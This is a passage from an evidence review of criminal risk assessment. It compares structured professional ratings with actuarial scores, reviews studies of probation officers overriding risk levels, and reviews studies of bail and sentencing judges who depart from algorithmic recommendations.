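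That need not improve the ranking much. In the table, the odds of violence among people flagged by the score are about three times as high if the rating flags them too, but adding the rating raises the AUC by only 0.03. The rating and the score differ for only 132 of the 1,000 people. The correlation between the two flags in this example is 0.71, close to the average of 0.72 that Chevalier found between ratings and totals, so real ratings may add similarly little in practice.

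The result also varied by tool. Ratings added significantly to the total in six of the eight HCR-20 samples that Chevalier lists, but in none of the four SAVRY samples. Only six studies had published this kind of analysis, so Chevalier wrote to the other researchers for their results, and 23% of them replied. The published effects were not significantly larger than the unpublished ones, which is reassuring, although researchers with disappointing results may have been less likely to reply.

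Chevalier says it is unclear what the rating captures that the total does not. It may reflect private information, such as the details in Marsh's letter, or better weighting, if assessors recognise that a history of violence should count for more than a poor work record. The difference matters to a court because a formula could weight the factors just as well, and would do so consistently, but could not use a fact that nobody had thought to include. A good test would be to fit the best possible weights to the twenty HCR-20 factors, check them on new people, and see whether the assessor's rating still improved the forecast.

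A second actuarial score, like human judgement, can add to the first. *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011) examined three actuarial tools for sexual reoffending that share many items and are about equally accurate, and found that each improved on the forecast from the others. Part of what a summary rating adds may therefore be what any second measurement would add, because the errors in two imperfect measures partly cancel out. A court might get some of the same benefit from a second score, which would cost less than an interview with a psychologist.

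### When the score and the rating disagree

When two measures are equally accurate, a rule that always follows one ignores the information in the other. In the table, people flagged by only one measure have a 9% risk, almost the same as the base rate of 10%. A court that had to follow the score would treat 66 of them as having a 21% risk, more than double the true figure. A court that always followed the assessor would make the same mistake about the other 66.

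It is less clear how to combine them. Helmus considers using the higher estimate, using the lower one and averaging the two. In this example, using the higher estimate means flagging anyone flagged by either measure, which would identify 76 of the 100 violent people but also flag 330 who would not be violent. Using the lower estimate means flagging only people flagged by both, which would identify 64 and wrongly flag 210. The choice between these rules, like the choice of any cut-off, depends on how a court weighs missed violence against needless detention. Averaging gives the best estimate of risk if the measures are equally good, but Helmus warns that it works less well when one of them predicts better or is better suited to the person being assessed.

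A court could set such a rule in advance, for instance by treating the assessor's rating as one more item in a formula, as Sawyer recommended in 1966. This differs from an override, in which the assessor sees the score and can change it. Chevalier's figures support the formula more directly than the override, since a statistical model combined the rating and the total, and no assessor chose between them. The figures also concern ratings and totals from the same tool, so researchers would still have to test whether adding an HCR-20 rating would improve on a VRAG score alone.

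### Flaws that affect scores as well as judgements

In most studies, researchers assess people from files, with time to follow the manual and no decision depending on the result. Chevalier compared 53 samples of this kind with 15 in which staff had assessed people for real decisions. The average AUC for totals was 0.71 in the research samples and 0.65 in the field, and for ratings it was 0.71 and 0.66. Using totals instead of ratings therefore did not prevent the drop in accuracy in the field.

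Chevalier suggests that the research assessors may have had more training than the police officers and nurses who do many assessments in the field. Staff may also act on field assessments and prevent some of the predicted violence.

Actuarial instruments can also predict poorly in routine practice. Boccaccini, Murrie and colleagues (2009) studied the Static-99, the predecessor of the Static-99R, in American proceedings to detain sexual offenders after their sentences. Its AUC for sexual violence was 0.55, barely better than guessing. A court should be wary of an expert who supports either kind of tool with accuracy figures from studies in which researchers did the scoring.

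Accuracy varied more by country than by method. In Chevalier's data, Dutch samples had average AUCs of 0.78 for totals and 0.79 for ratings, while American samples averaged 0.59 for both. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon similarly found the Static-99 considerably more accurate in British studies than in Canadian ones. They suspected this was partly because Britain has comprehensive national criminal records. If records miss offences, some people who reoffended will be counted as non-reoffenders, and any tool will look less accurate than it is.

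Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Guy found almost the same average AUC in journal articles (0.69) as in theses, conference papers and other sources (0.68). But Hanson and Morton-Bourgon found that published results for sexual offenders, across all kinds of assessment, were noticeably better than unpublished ones. Au and colleagues found signs that small studies with poor results for the VRAG-R might be missing from the literature. In Chevalier's data, the AUC was lower in larger samples, by about 0.02 per 100 people for totals and 0.03 for ratings. That could happen if small studies are published only when their results are good, or if large studies tend to use busier and less specialised assessors. In either case, the published averages are probably somewhat too high for both methods.

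People who design tools also evaluate them. Guy and Chevalier each checked whether studies co-written by a structured tool's designer reported better accuracy, and neither found a significant difference. A 2013 meta-analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel did find such an effect, and Guy cites work by Marcus and colleagues that found the effect for three actuarial tools, including the VRAG. Two designers of the SARA, a structured guide for assaults on partners, co-wrote a 2012 study of its use by Swedish police. The result ran against the expected bias, because the total predicted further police contact significantly better than the rating did.

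The reviewers have ties to the instruments too. Kevin Douglas and Stephen Hart, who co-wrote the current HCR-20, supervised Guy's thesis, and Hanson helped create the Static-99. It is reassuring that reviewers from both camps found structured totals and actuarial scores about equally accurate.

Single studies supporting either side are easier to find. Palo Alto University's *When Assessing Sexual Violence, Guided Clinical Decision Making Can Outperform Algorithms* describes a study of the RSVP, a structured guide. Hart helped to write the guide and is one of the study's three authors. Palo Alto University's *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism* describes one that favoured actuarial tools over tools that include professional judgement. Both studies concern sexual offending, and neither outweighs a comparison across 69 samples.

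In court, one side often hires the expert, and Murrie and colleagues (2013) found that experts' scores tended to favour the side that had retained them. According to Helmus, the Static-99R was much less vulnerable to this than the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, the scale on which Potenza scored 20. The Static-99R has detailed scoring rules, while the Psychopathy Checklist leaves more to the assessor's impression. A numerical score can therefore still favour one side if the assessor has discretion in scoring.

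A summary risk rating leaves even more discretion, since no rule determines how an expert gets from the factors to "high". It is reasonable to expect more partisanship in these ratings, but the comparison Helmus cites did not measure this because it involved two scored instruments. Partisan scoring of a single item can also bias an actuarial score. The Psychopathy Checklist is the most heavily weighted item on the original VRAG and can add up to 12 points, enough to move a person up one or two of the nine bins. The VRAG-R uses only the checklist's items on antisocial behaviour, which an opposing expert can more easily check against the records.

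## What happens when professionals override scores

Chevalier used a statistical model to combine ratings with scores, but in prisons and probation services staff combine them themselves when they override the risk level that a score produces. Many services record both the original and the changed level, so researchers can compare each with what the person later did. These records also avoid much of the selective labels problem, because most of these people live in the community whether or not an officer changes their level.

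An override improves a forecast only if officers can identify the people whose scores are wrong. In nearly every study, the original risk levels have predicted reoffending better than the overridden ones. Most of the evidence concerns new arrests of any kind, not violence specifically.

### The federal probation records

The largest study comes from the US federal probation service. Officers there use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), an actuarial instrument with 15 items on criminal history, work and education, drugs and alcohol, social networks and attitudes. The total score sets each person's risk level as low, low/moderate, moderate or high. Officers can change the level if a supervisor approves. Judicial policy lists four grounds for doing so: sexual offending, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and youth combined with a long criminal record. An officer who changes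 the level for any other reason must write a justification, and researchers call this change a discretionary override.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment. Officers had overridden the score for 10.6% of them, and about 99% of these overrides raised the risk level. The table covers only the people with overrides and gives the AUC for any new arrest.

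| Type of override | People | Arrested within two years | AUC, original level | AUC, changed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual offending policy | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The figure in the first row fell to 0.51 mostly because officers put 93% of these people at the highest level, and a label that nearly everybody shares cannot separate those who reoffend from those who do not. Discretionary overrides lowered the figure much less.

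These AUCs can miss the benefit of a correct override because they compare people with overrides only with one another. They leave out the comparison that matters most to an officer, which is with the people whose levels the officer left unchanged. Suppose an officer correctly identifies 50 people who are more dangerous than their scores imply and raises each by one level. Their order relative to one another stays the same, so the AUC within the group does not change, even though the overrides were correct.

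Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten made that comparison in an earlier study of the same service, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (2016). They analysed 58,524 assessments, of which officers had overridden 9.4%. The table gives one-year arrest rates for people whom officers left at their original risk level and people whom they raised to the highest.

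| Original level | Any arrest, left alone | Any arrest, raised to high | Violent arrest, left alone | Violent arrest, raised to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| High | 32.0% | | 8.7% | |

Among people with the same original level, those whom officers raised to the highest level had almost exactly the same arrest rate as the rest, so the officers' choices appear not to have helped predict who would be arrested. The evidence on violence is weaker. Officers raised 1,272 people from low to high, and 0.6% of that group is about eight people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

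### Whom officers move up, and why

In the 2016 data, officers overrode the score for 77% of people convicted of sexual offences, compared with 12% for firearms offences and 11% for violent ones. This was mostly due to a policy recommending that officers place people with sexual offences at the highest level while they investigated, then lower those who turned out not to be especially dangerous. Both federal studies used first assessments, so they may have recorded some people at a level that was meant to be temporary.

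The policy predicted arrest poorly. In the 2020 study, 13.6% of the people whose level was raised under it had a new arrest within two years, compared with 18.9% of everyone in the study. Cohen and colleagues report that some officers regarded people convicted of sexual offences as untreatable and thought the service should err on the side of caution. Later research found that the PCRA predicts general and violent reoffending in this group. The service now tells officers to finish the background investigation before they set a level.

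Caution can be a reasonable motive for overriding a score. A service might watch a man closely because the crime he could commit is so serious, even if he is unlikely to commit it. But that is a decision about how much risk to accept, like those counties make when they write their PSA tables. If the service records it as "high risk", the next reader of the file will take it to mean that the man is likely to reoffend.

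Canadian officers have treated sexual offences similarly without the federal policy. In a 2012 study by Wormith and others, they overrode the scores of 35% of adults convicted of sexual offences and 15% of other adults. Schmidt and others (2016) found rates of 74% for adolescents who had committed sexual offences and 42% for other adolescents, and all of those overrides raised the risk level. Helmus attributes part of this to an "ick factor", disgust at the offence that leads assessors to overstate the risk.

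Discretionary overrides show more of the officers' own reasoning. The most common reason in the 2020 study was drug or alcohol problems, given in 25% of cases. Mental health came next, at 14%, followed by failure to comply with supervision and a history of violence or a tendency toward it, at 12% each. More than half of the reasons concerned things the PCRA already measures, such as drug use, criminal history and employment. Officers who wrote at length about someone's addiction may have believed that the tool gave it too little weight. If so, they were counting the same fact twice and reweighing recorded facts, which formulas usually do better.

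In 9% of discretionary overrides, the officer mentioned that the person had to wear a monitoring device or follow a similar condition. Monitoring takes up an officer's time, so officers may have raised the person's level to account for the extra work rather than to predict higher risk. A low arrest rate among these people does not mean that the officer misjudged them, but it does make the recorded level a worse guide to risk.

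Overrides that lower the risk level may be better. In the 2020 study, officers lowered 175 people to the low level, 9.7% of whom were rearrested. Most had started at low/moderate, where the rate among people with overrides was 18.7%. Helmus reports that Wormith and his colleagues also found early signs that downward overrides had merit. However, the 9.7% represents only 17 people.

### Results from other services

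In Ontario, officers use a related actuarial instrument, the LSI-OR. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, studied 40,539 people and found that 94.1% of overrides raised the person's risk level. How often officers made overrides varied with the person's gender, race and offence. The changed levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original levels or the total scores.

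The result was milder for Ohio's tool for young offenders. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, found that risk levels predicted reoffending both before and after overrides, but that the original levels predicted it more strongly. Cohen and colleagues note in their 2020 review that the difference was not statistically significant.

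In Minnesota, a committee sets the final risk level for people leaving prison after a sexual offence, and that level determines how widely the authorities notify the public. The committee includes the prison warden or head of the treatment facility, a police officer, a treatment professional, a caseworker and a victim services professional. It starts from an actuarial score, the MnSOST-3, and may also consider facts such as a stated intention to reoffend or a disabling illness. These resemble Meehl's broken-leg cases, which are supposed to be rare, but Palo Alto University reports that the committee overrode the score in about half of cases.

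Duwe and Rocque (2018) compared the two sets of levels for 441 of these people. The score's level was strongly related to new arrests for sexual offences over four years, but the committee's level, according to Helmus, had little or no relationship with them. This evidence is useful because it concerns the crime the committee was trying to prevent, whereas the federal studies counted arrests of any kind. However, it is based on few events, as only 26 of the 650 people in the full sample had a new arrest for a sexual offence.

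The table sets these results beside those of Schmidt and others and of Guay and Parent (2018), who studied Canadian adults.

| Group and tool | People | Share overridden | Forecast after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario adults, LSI-OR | 40,539 | 15.4% | Generally worse |
| Ohio adolescents, OYAS | 11,008 | 7% | Worse, perhaps by chance |
| Canadian adults, LS/CMI | 3,646 | 6.5% | Worse among those overridden |
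| Minnesota adults, MnSOST-3 | 441 | About half | Much worse |
| Canadian adolescents, YLS/CMI | 388 | 42% to 74% | Worse |

Where researchers have measured violent reoffending separately, overrides have also made forecasts of it less accurate. This happened in the adolescent study by Schmidt and others, and in two studies of Canadian adults by Wormith and others in 2012 and 2015. The two adult samples were almost the same size and probably overlap, so the studies should not count as independent results. Wormith, who also co-wrote the Ontario study, received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI.

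Guay and Parent's study suggests that overrides can reduce accuracy even when staff use them sparingly and in both directions. Managers had trained the staff in the research and asked them to override scores in no more than about 5% of cases. The staff came close to that limit, and they lowered the risk ratings of more people (144) than they raised (93). The forecasts for those people still became less accurate.

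A likely reason is that officers disagree about when an override is warranted. Hanson and colleagues (2007) measured agreement on override decisions in Canada's Dynamic Supervision Project, a study of people under community supervision for sexual offences. Helmus gives the result as 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. When agreement is that low, whether a person gets an override depends largely on which officer handles the case, so the decision can reflect little about the person. A few officers may still be good at it. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that a small fraction of bail judges outperformed an algorithm.

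### Could supervision hide a sound override?

All these comparisons may count some sound overrides as mistakes. An officer who raises someone's risk level also has that person supervised more closely, and if the supervision prevents a crime, the override looks wrong.

Federal officers acted on their overrides. In the 2016 study, low-scoring people without overrides averaged 1.1 contacts a month, counting both meetings with the person and conversations with employers, relatives and others. Those whom officers raised to high risk averaged 3.1. Among low-scoring people, 10% of those without overrides received treatment through the probation office's contracts, compared with 55% of those with overrides.

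Cohen and colleagues reject the idea that supervision explains their 2020 results. They point out that people with overrides had an overall arrest rate of 15.0% whether sorted by original or changed level. But the overall rate has to be the same because these are the same people, and it cannot show how many of them would have had a new arrest under ordinary supervision.

Comparing people who received similar supervision gives a better answer. Low-scoring people whom officers raised to the high level had about as many monthly contacts (3.1) as people who scored high (3.3). Yet 4.2% of the first group had a new arrest within a year, compared with 32% of the second. The number of contacts cannot explain a gap that large. The first group received more treatment, which may explain some of it, but it is hard to believe they ever belonged at the highest level.

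Supervision could still hide a smaller amount of officers' skill. For example, the low-scoring people they chose might have had an arrest rate of 6% without closer supervision, which cut it to 4%. But to produce the federal results, supervision would have had to cancel the extra risk almost exactly at all three levels, which would be quite a coincidence.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole in Georgia, seems to support officers' decisions to override scores. It used records of people released between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10, which corresponded to standard, high or specialised supervision, and officers could choose a different level. The study concentrated on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. Within three years, 62% of those at the recommended level had a new arrest of any kind, compared with 55% of those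 whom officers had moved up and 63% of those they had moved down. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimated that upward overrides reduced the chance of a new arrest by 5 to 8 percentage points. Downward overrides had no significant effect.

According to the paper, Georgia assigned officers to parolees at random. As with strict and lenient judges, comparing the parolees of officers who often raise levels with those of officers who rarely do would therefore give a fair estimate of what the overrides did. The paper's main analysis instead compares people whom officers moved with people whom they left alone. Random assignment of officers does not make those two groups alike, because each officer still chose whom to move.

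People whom officers moved up had more convictions for violence than the comparison group, which probably worried the officers, but they were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for property and drug offences. When the authors added criminal history to the analysis, the estimated benefit shrank from 8 points to 6, which implies that the records of the people moved up already made a new arrest less likely. This suggests the authors are wrong to argue that the true benefit must be larger than their estimate because officers pick riskier people. Differences that nobody recorded could also have made a new arrest less likely.

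The paper also has smaller problems. One table lists 1,254 people moved up and 941 moved down, while another reverses the two numbers. Powell works for the Georgia agency whose officers made the decisions. The manuscript is still a working paper.

Even if the benefit is real, it would show that closer supervision prevented some arrests, but not that officers knew who needed it. If closer supervision helps anybody near a cut-off, officers would get the same result by choosing people at random. Evidence of skill would be a finding that closer supervision helps the people officers choose more than it helps others with the same score. The result for downward overrides hints at such skill, since officers gave these people less supervision without a clear rise in arrests. But it would also fit a simpler explanation, that the amount of supervision makes little difference.

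Other research mostly favours the simpler explanation. In *Parole Supervision on the Margins*, LaForest-Tucker (2024) studied Pennsylvania, where a risk score determines how often parolees meet their officers. People just above and just below a cut-off are nearly alike, so a difference in their later behaviour probably comes from the supervision. Meeting once a month instead of once every three months reduced reoffending by around 10%, but meeting twice a month instead of once increased it by around 5%. He also cites several randomised trials in which intensive probation did no better than ordinary probation. The length of supervision may also matter little. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision*, an NBER working paper, found that when Illinois cut some parole terms from twelve months to six, the rate of return to prison for new crimes did not change.

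Closer supervision can make a correct override look wrong by preventing an arrest. If it prevents few arrests, this cannot happen often. The Pennsylvania result allows for a few such cases, especially among low-scoring people whom officers had previously seen only every few months.

### Why a structured rating is different

Overriding a score is a different task from making a summary risk rating with the HCR-20, although both depend on professional judgement and a lawyer might therefore cite these studies against an expert who used the HCR-20. A probation officer considering an override starts with the risk level from the PCRA score and looks for a reason to change it. The officer has no researched list of further facts to consider and no guide to how much each should count. An assessor using the HCR-20 starts with a list of factors instead of a risk level. Drug use is one of those factors,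 and the assessor can decide that it matters a lot or hardly at all. In an override, drug use that has already raised the score can also be the officer's reason for raising the level further.

In Chevalier's samples, summary ratings improved on predictions from the total score alone. But in the federal records, people whom officers moved up three levels, from low to high, were arrested at almost the same rate as low-scoring people whose level officers left unchanged. Differences in study design may explain part of this contrast. Chevalier drew mostly on research assessments and outcomes involving violence. The override studies usually counted any arrest, and they involved busy staff who changed the risk level in a minority of cases.

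Overriding a score and making a structured judgement are different practices, so evidence about one does not settle the value of the other. Poor results for overrides do not show that an HCR-20 rating is worse than the HCR-20 total, and Duwe and Rocque go too far when they write that judgement predicts less well than actuarial methods whether or not it is structured. A clinician who completes the HCR-20, looks at the VRAG score and then adjusts it is overriding that score, however carefully they completed the HCR-20, so good results for HCR-20 ratings do not show that clinicians should be free to make such changes.

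Listing the permitted reasons for an override in advance is not enough either. The federal policy on sexual offending did so and produced the least accurate risk levels of all. It changed people's levels by a large amount because of one fact, although people with that fact had fewer new arrests than average. Officers using their own discretion usually moved people by only one level and lost less accuracy. A rule for overrides needs evidence that each permitted reason predicts the outcome among people with the same score, and evidence of how far it should move them.

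Banning overrides would not necessarily remove professional judgement. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers might adjust how they score items to get the risk level they want, or supervise low-risk people more closely anyway. They prefer to keep overrides but make them rare, and cite advice from tool developers that staff should override no more than 10% of scores, or perhaps only 2% or 3%. Duwe and Rocque suggest limiting the kinds of case in which staff may override a score and how far they may change it.

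Helmus says assessors should never adjust an actuarial result, but may consider other facts separately when they advise a court, and should usually give those facts little weight. She makes exceptions for people with severe mobility impairments and people who tell the assessor they plan to reoffend. Marsh's letter comes close to the second exception. Under her approach, his assessor would report the score and its 8% rate unchanged, then describe the letter and explain why it makes this case different. The parole board could then see how much of the assessor's opinion came from the score and how much from the letter.

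## How judges use scores: observational studies

Judges' departures from a score are harder to evaluate than probation officers', because when a judge rejects a recommendation to release someone, that person goes to jail and nobody learns what they would have done if released. Economists have found ways around this selective labels problem, mostly in courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. They have studied missed hearings, new arrests and new convictions far more often than violence.

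### What a binding algorithm might have done

Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and another 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900, and 100 of them miss a hearing or have a new arrest. The strict judge releases 800, and 85 of them do. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be similar, and the strict judge's 100 extra detentions prevented about 15 defendants from missing a hearing or having a new arrest.

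An algorithm could instead choose the 100 extra people to detain by picking those with the highest scores among the 900 the lenient judge released. The outcomes of all 900 are known, so nobody has to guess how a detained person would have behaved. If 30 of the 100 failed, the other 800 include 70 failures, compared with the strict judge's 85.

Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment in this way in their 2018 study of bail. They tried a range of assumptions about what defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would have done if released. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that letting a machine-learning model decide could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures mostly reflect missed hearings, so they are a poor guide to how much violence a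 binding score would prevent.

The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants, releasing people with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained extra people from all parts of the risk range rather than just more from the top, much like the strict judge in the example, whose extra detentions included only 15 failures in 100.

These simulated gains depend on the assumption that judges care only about the outcome the model predicts. This is fairly reasonable for these courts, where the law required judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. The gains also remained when the analysis allowed for judges who favoured defendants with jobs or spouses.

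Rambachan (2024) re-analysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's only where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether replacing all their decisions was also better depended on how much weight one gives to detention and to misconduct. This result supports making a score binding in some kinds of case more than it supports making it binding in all.

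### An advisory score in Virginia

Simulations of this kind replace the judge, but most courts use scores only as advice, as Virginia did at sentencing. When the state abolished parole in 1994, it expected violent offenders to serve longer terms and needed to free prison beds for them. It set a goal of keeping a quarter of non-violent offenders out of jail or prison, and its sentencing commission built a score to choose them.

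From July 2002, Virginia used the score statewide for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent conviction and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The score predicts whether a person will be convicted of any new felony within three years of release. If someone scored below a cut-off, the guidelines' cover sheet had a tick beside "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which the judge could ignore. The alternative could be probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter term in jail.

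*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score, but that incarceration did not fall and public safety did not detectably improve. To test whether judges paid attention to the score, Stevenson and Doleac compared people just below the cut-off with very similar people just above it. In the 2019 draft, those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Even so, judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of cases.

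The study then compared sentences and reoffending before and after the score was introduced, with ineligible defendants as a comparison group to account for other changes over time. Incarceration did not fall, because judges became more lenient to some defendants but harsher to others. According to the draft, sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Virginia had designed the score only to reduce sentences, but judges seem to have treated a missing tick as a reason to be harsher.

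This reshuffling also did not noticeably reduce reoffending. One estimate in the online appendix (2023) is that the rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, from a little under one in five. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.8, so a large gain in safety is unlikely.

Part of the explanation is how judges treated the young. Being under 30 adds 13 points to the Virginia score, while five or more earlier terms in jail or prison add only nine. Courts, however, have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do. Among people with the same score, the same recommended sentence and the same judge, young defendants received sentences about 23% shorter than older ones. (The draft counts people under 23 as young.)

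A judge who is lenient with young defendants may know that young people reoffend more. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that bail judges are also reluctant to detain young people, whatever the law tells them to consider. If so, some of the mistakes that Kleinberg and colleagues found were deliberate, and judges would not want some of the gains the researchers simulated.

The score was also weak. Its AUC for a new felony conviction was 0.58, and a machine-learning model built for the study with much more information reached only 0.59. As the paper notes, the people scored had all been convicted of fairly similar, non-violent offences, which makes them hard to tell apart. With a score this weak, judges could not have prevented many crimes even by following it every time, so Virginia is a poor test of whether judges lose the benefit of a good score by departing from it.

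Black defendants also received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, recommended sentence and judge. The gap remained when Dyevre and Shahvaroughi controlled for a second risk estimate that included race, so a higher risk of reoffending does not seem to explain it. They suggest bias against an out-group, though unrecorded differences between the cases could also contribute.

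The draft reports that white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to score as low risk than Black defendants facing the same recommended sentence. Across the state, introducing the score had no detectable effect on racial differences in sentencing, but the differences grew in the courts where the score had most influence.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed the recommendations. They found that judges would have incarcerated fewer people overall but given young people longer sentences. In the draft, introducing the score raised the chance of incarceration for people under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. Full compliance would have raised it by 15 points.

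The overall effect depends on what counts as following the recommendation. If every low-risk person had avoided custody, the share of eligible defendants locked up would have fallen by 19 percentage points. If low-risk people facing prison had instead spent a year in jail, it would have fallen by 7 points. If high-risk people had also received the average sentence for their score and guidelines, it would have risen by 5 points. A state that wants a binding score must therefore specify what the judge has to do.

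The simulation also suggested slightly more reoffending under strict adherence. The true rise could be larger, because the authors assumed that people in custody would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

Over time, the score's influence on sentences appeared to fade. Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, also found that its use varied greatly among Virginia judges. One likely reason judges ignore it is that a recommendation for treatment is of little use in a county with no treatment programme. When Monahan, Metz and Garrett surveyed the state's judges, a strong majority agreed that sentences for eligible offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a strong majority also rated the local alternatives to prison as inadequate at best.

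### The judges who did better than the score

Sentencing serves several purposes, so it is hard to tell from a sentence whether a judge misjudged the risk. It is easier to tell from a bail decision. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that came before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, defined in the study as missing a hearing or being arrested again.

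The city had its own tool, which scored each of these risks from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for everyone who scored 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge who releases more people than the tool recommends may simply be willing to accept more risk. To avoid counting this as an error, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

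Some of that 80% had gone to jail, so the researchers had to estimate how those defendants would have behaved if released. They used the near-random assignment of cases to judges on the same shifts. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone below that score had gone free.

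By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool. The overall rate was about 16%. On new arrests for violence alone, 94% of judges did worse, even though the tool forecasts arrests in general.

The result depends heavily on the use of random assignment. An analysis that did not use it could establish only that the share of judges who did worse was between 0% and 98%. When the analysis used it, the result was fairly stable across groups of defendants, with at least 74% of judges doing worse in each group.

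The authors also estimated that 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, but this result is less secure. The figure ranged from 41% to 92% when they changed details of the method. It also depends on a surprisingly low estimate of misconduct among the detained defendants. Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct, while the authors estimate that 14.7% would have done so if everybody had been released. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. Yet many of them had the highest score, and among people with that score whom judges did release, the rate was 29%. The judges may have chosen that badly, or the line used to estimate the 14.7% may end too low. This problem affects the comparison with the tool less, because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so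 the line did not have to extend as far.

The 90% here and Rambachan's 20% measure different things. Rambachan's figure is the minimum share of judges who made systematic mistakes that their preferences cannot explain. Angelova and colleagues estimated the share of judges who did worse on average than one tool, in a different set of cases.

### What the better judges noticed

The estimates for individual judges were too uncertain to identify exactly who belonged to the top 10%, so the study separated the judges who were very likely to be worse than the tool from all the rest. The remaining group included somewhat more than 10% of judges and handled about a fifth of the cases. Misconduct among the people they released was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the tool, while for the judges very likely to be worse it was 3.5 points higher.

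The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often and used the facts in the score similarly. To find the difference between them, Angelova and colleagues trained models to imitate each group's decisions from those facts, roughly as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as Goldberg's clinicians generally had, but the better judges did better than theirs. When the better judges departed from their usual practice, they seem to have drawn on useful private information, whereas the weaker judges' departures were mostly noise.

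Judges got little of this information from watching the defendant. They generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The report included facts that the score did not use. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of these facts changed the chance of release among defendants with the same score and similar records.

| Fact in the report | Better judges | Other judges |
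|---|---|---|
| No telephone number | −6 | −10 |
| Address in another state | −3 | −9 |
| Charge of violence against an adult | −4 | −2 |
| Aggravating factor, such as a threat to others | 0 | +2 |

According to the study, the first two facts were not particularly good predictors of misconduct, but the last two were. The weaker judges therefore gave too much weight to a missing telephone number and too little to signs of danger. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and ability to pay, and less to demographic facts such as race.

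The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' release rate did not change. Across all judges, the drop was concentrated among defendants who were not white.

Some of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set rather than from forecasting. Compared with the others, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to set cash bail, 13 points more likely to order supervision and 7 points more likely to forbid contact with someone such as a victim. If those conditions prevented some misconduct, these judges would look like better forecasters than they were.

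A court that wanted to bind most judges to the score but exempt the good ones would need many cases to identify a good judge with any confidence. Skill was fairly consistent, since a judge's results in the first half of his or her cases helped to predict results in the second half. A judge's background offers little help. Years of experience and a law degree made no clear difference, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

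Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges which extra facts are worth considering, or adding those facts to the algorithm. The second option weakens the usual case for discretion, because much of the useful information that judges had and the algorithm lacked was already on a printed form.

### When a recommendation protects the judge

Judges may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Virginia's second score, for people convicted of rape or sexual assault, is closer to a forecast of violence than the state's other score because it predicts an arrest for a new sexual offence or another crime against a person. A high score raises the upper limit of the recommended sentence by up to 300%, and a low score leaves the limit unchanged. Yet Stevenson and Doleac found in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences rose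 for sexual assault but fell for rape. In the 2019 draft of their other paper, they estimate the fall at about 24%.

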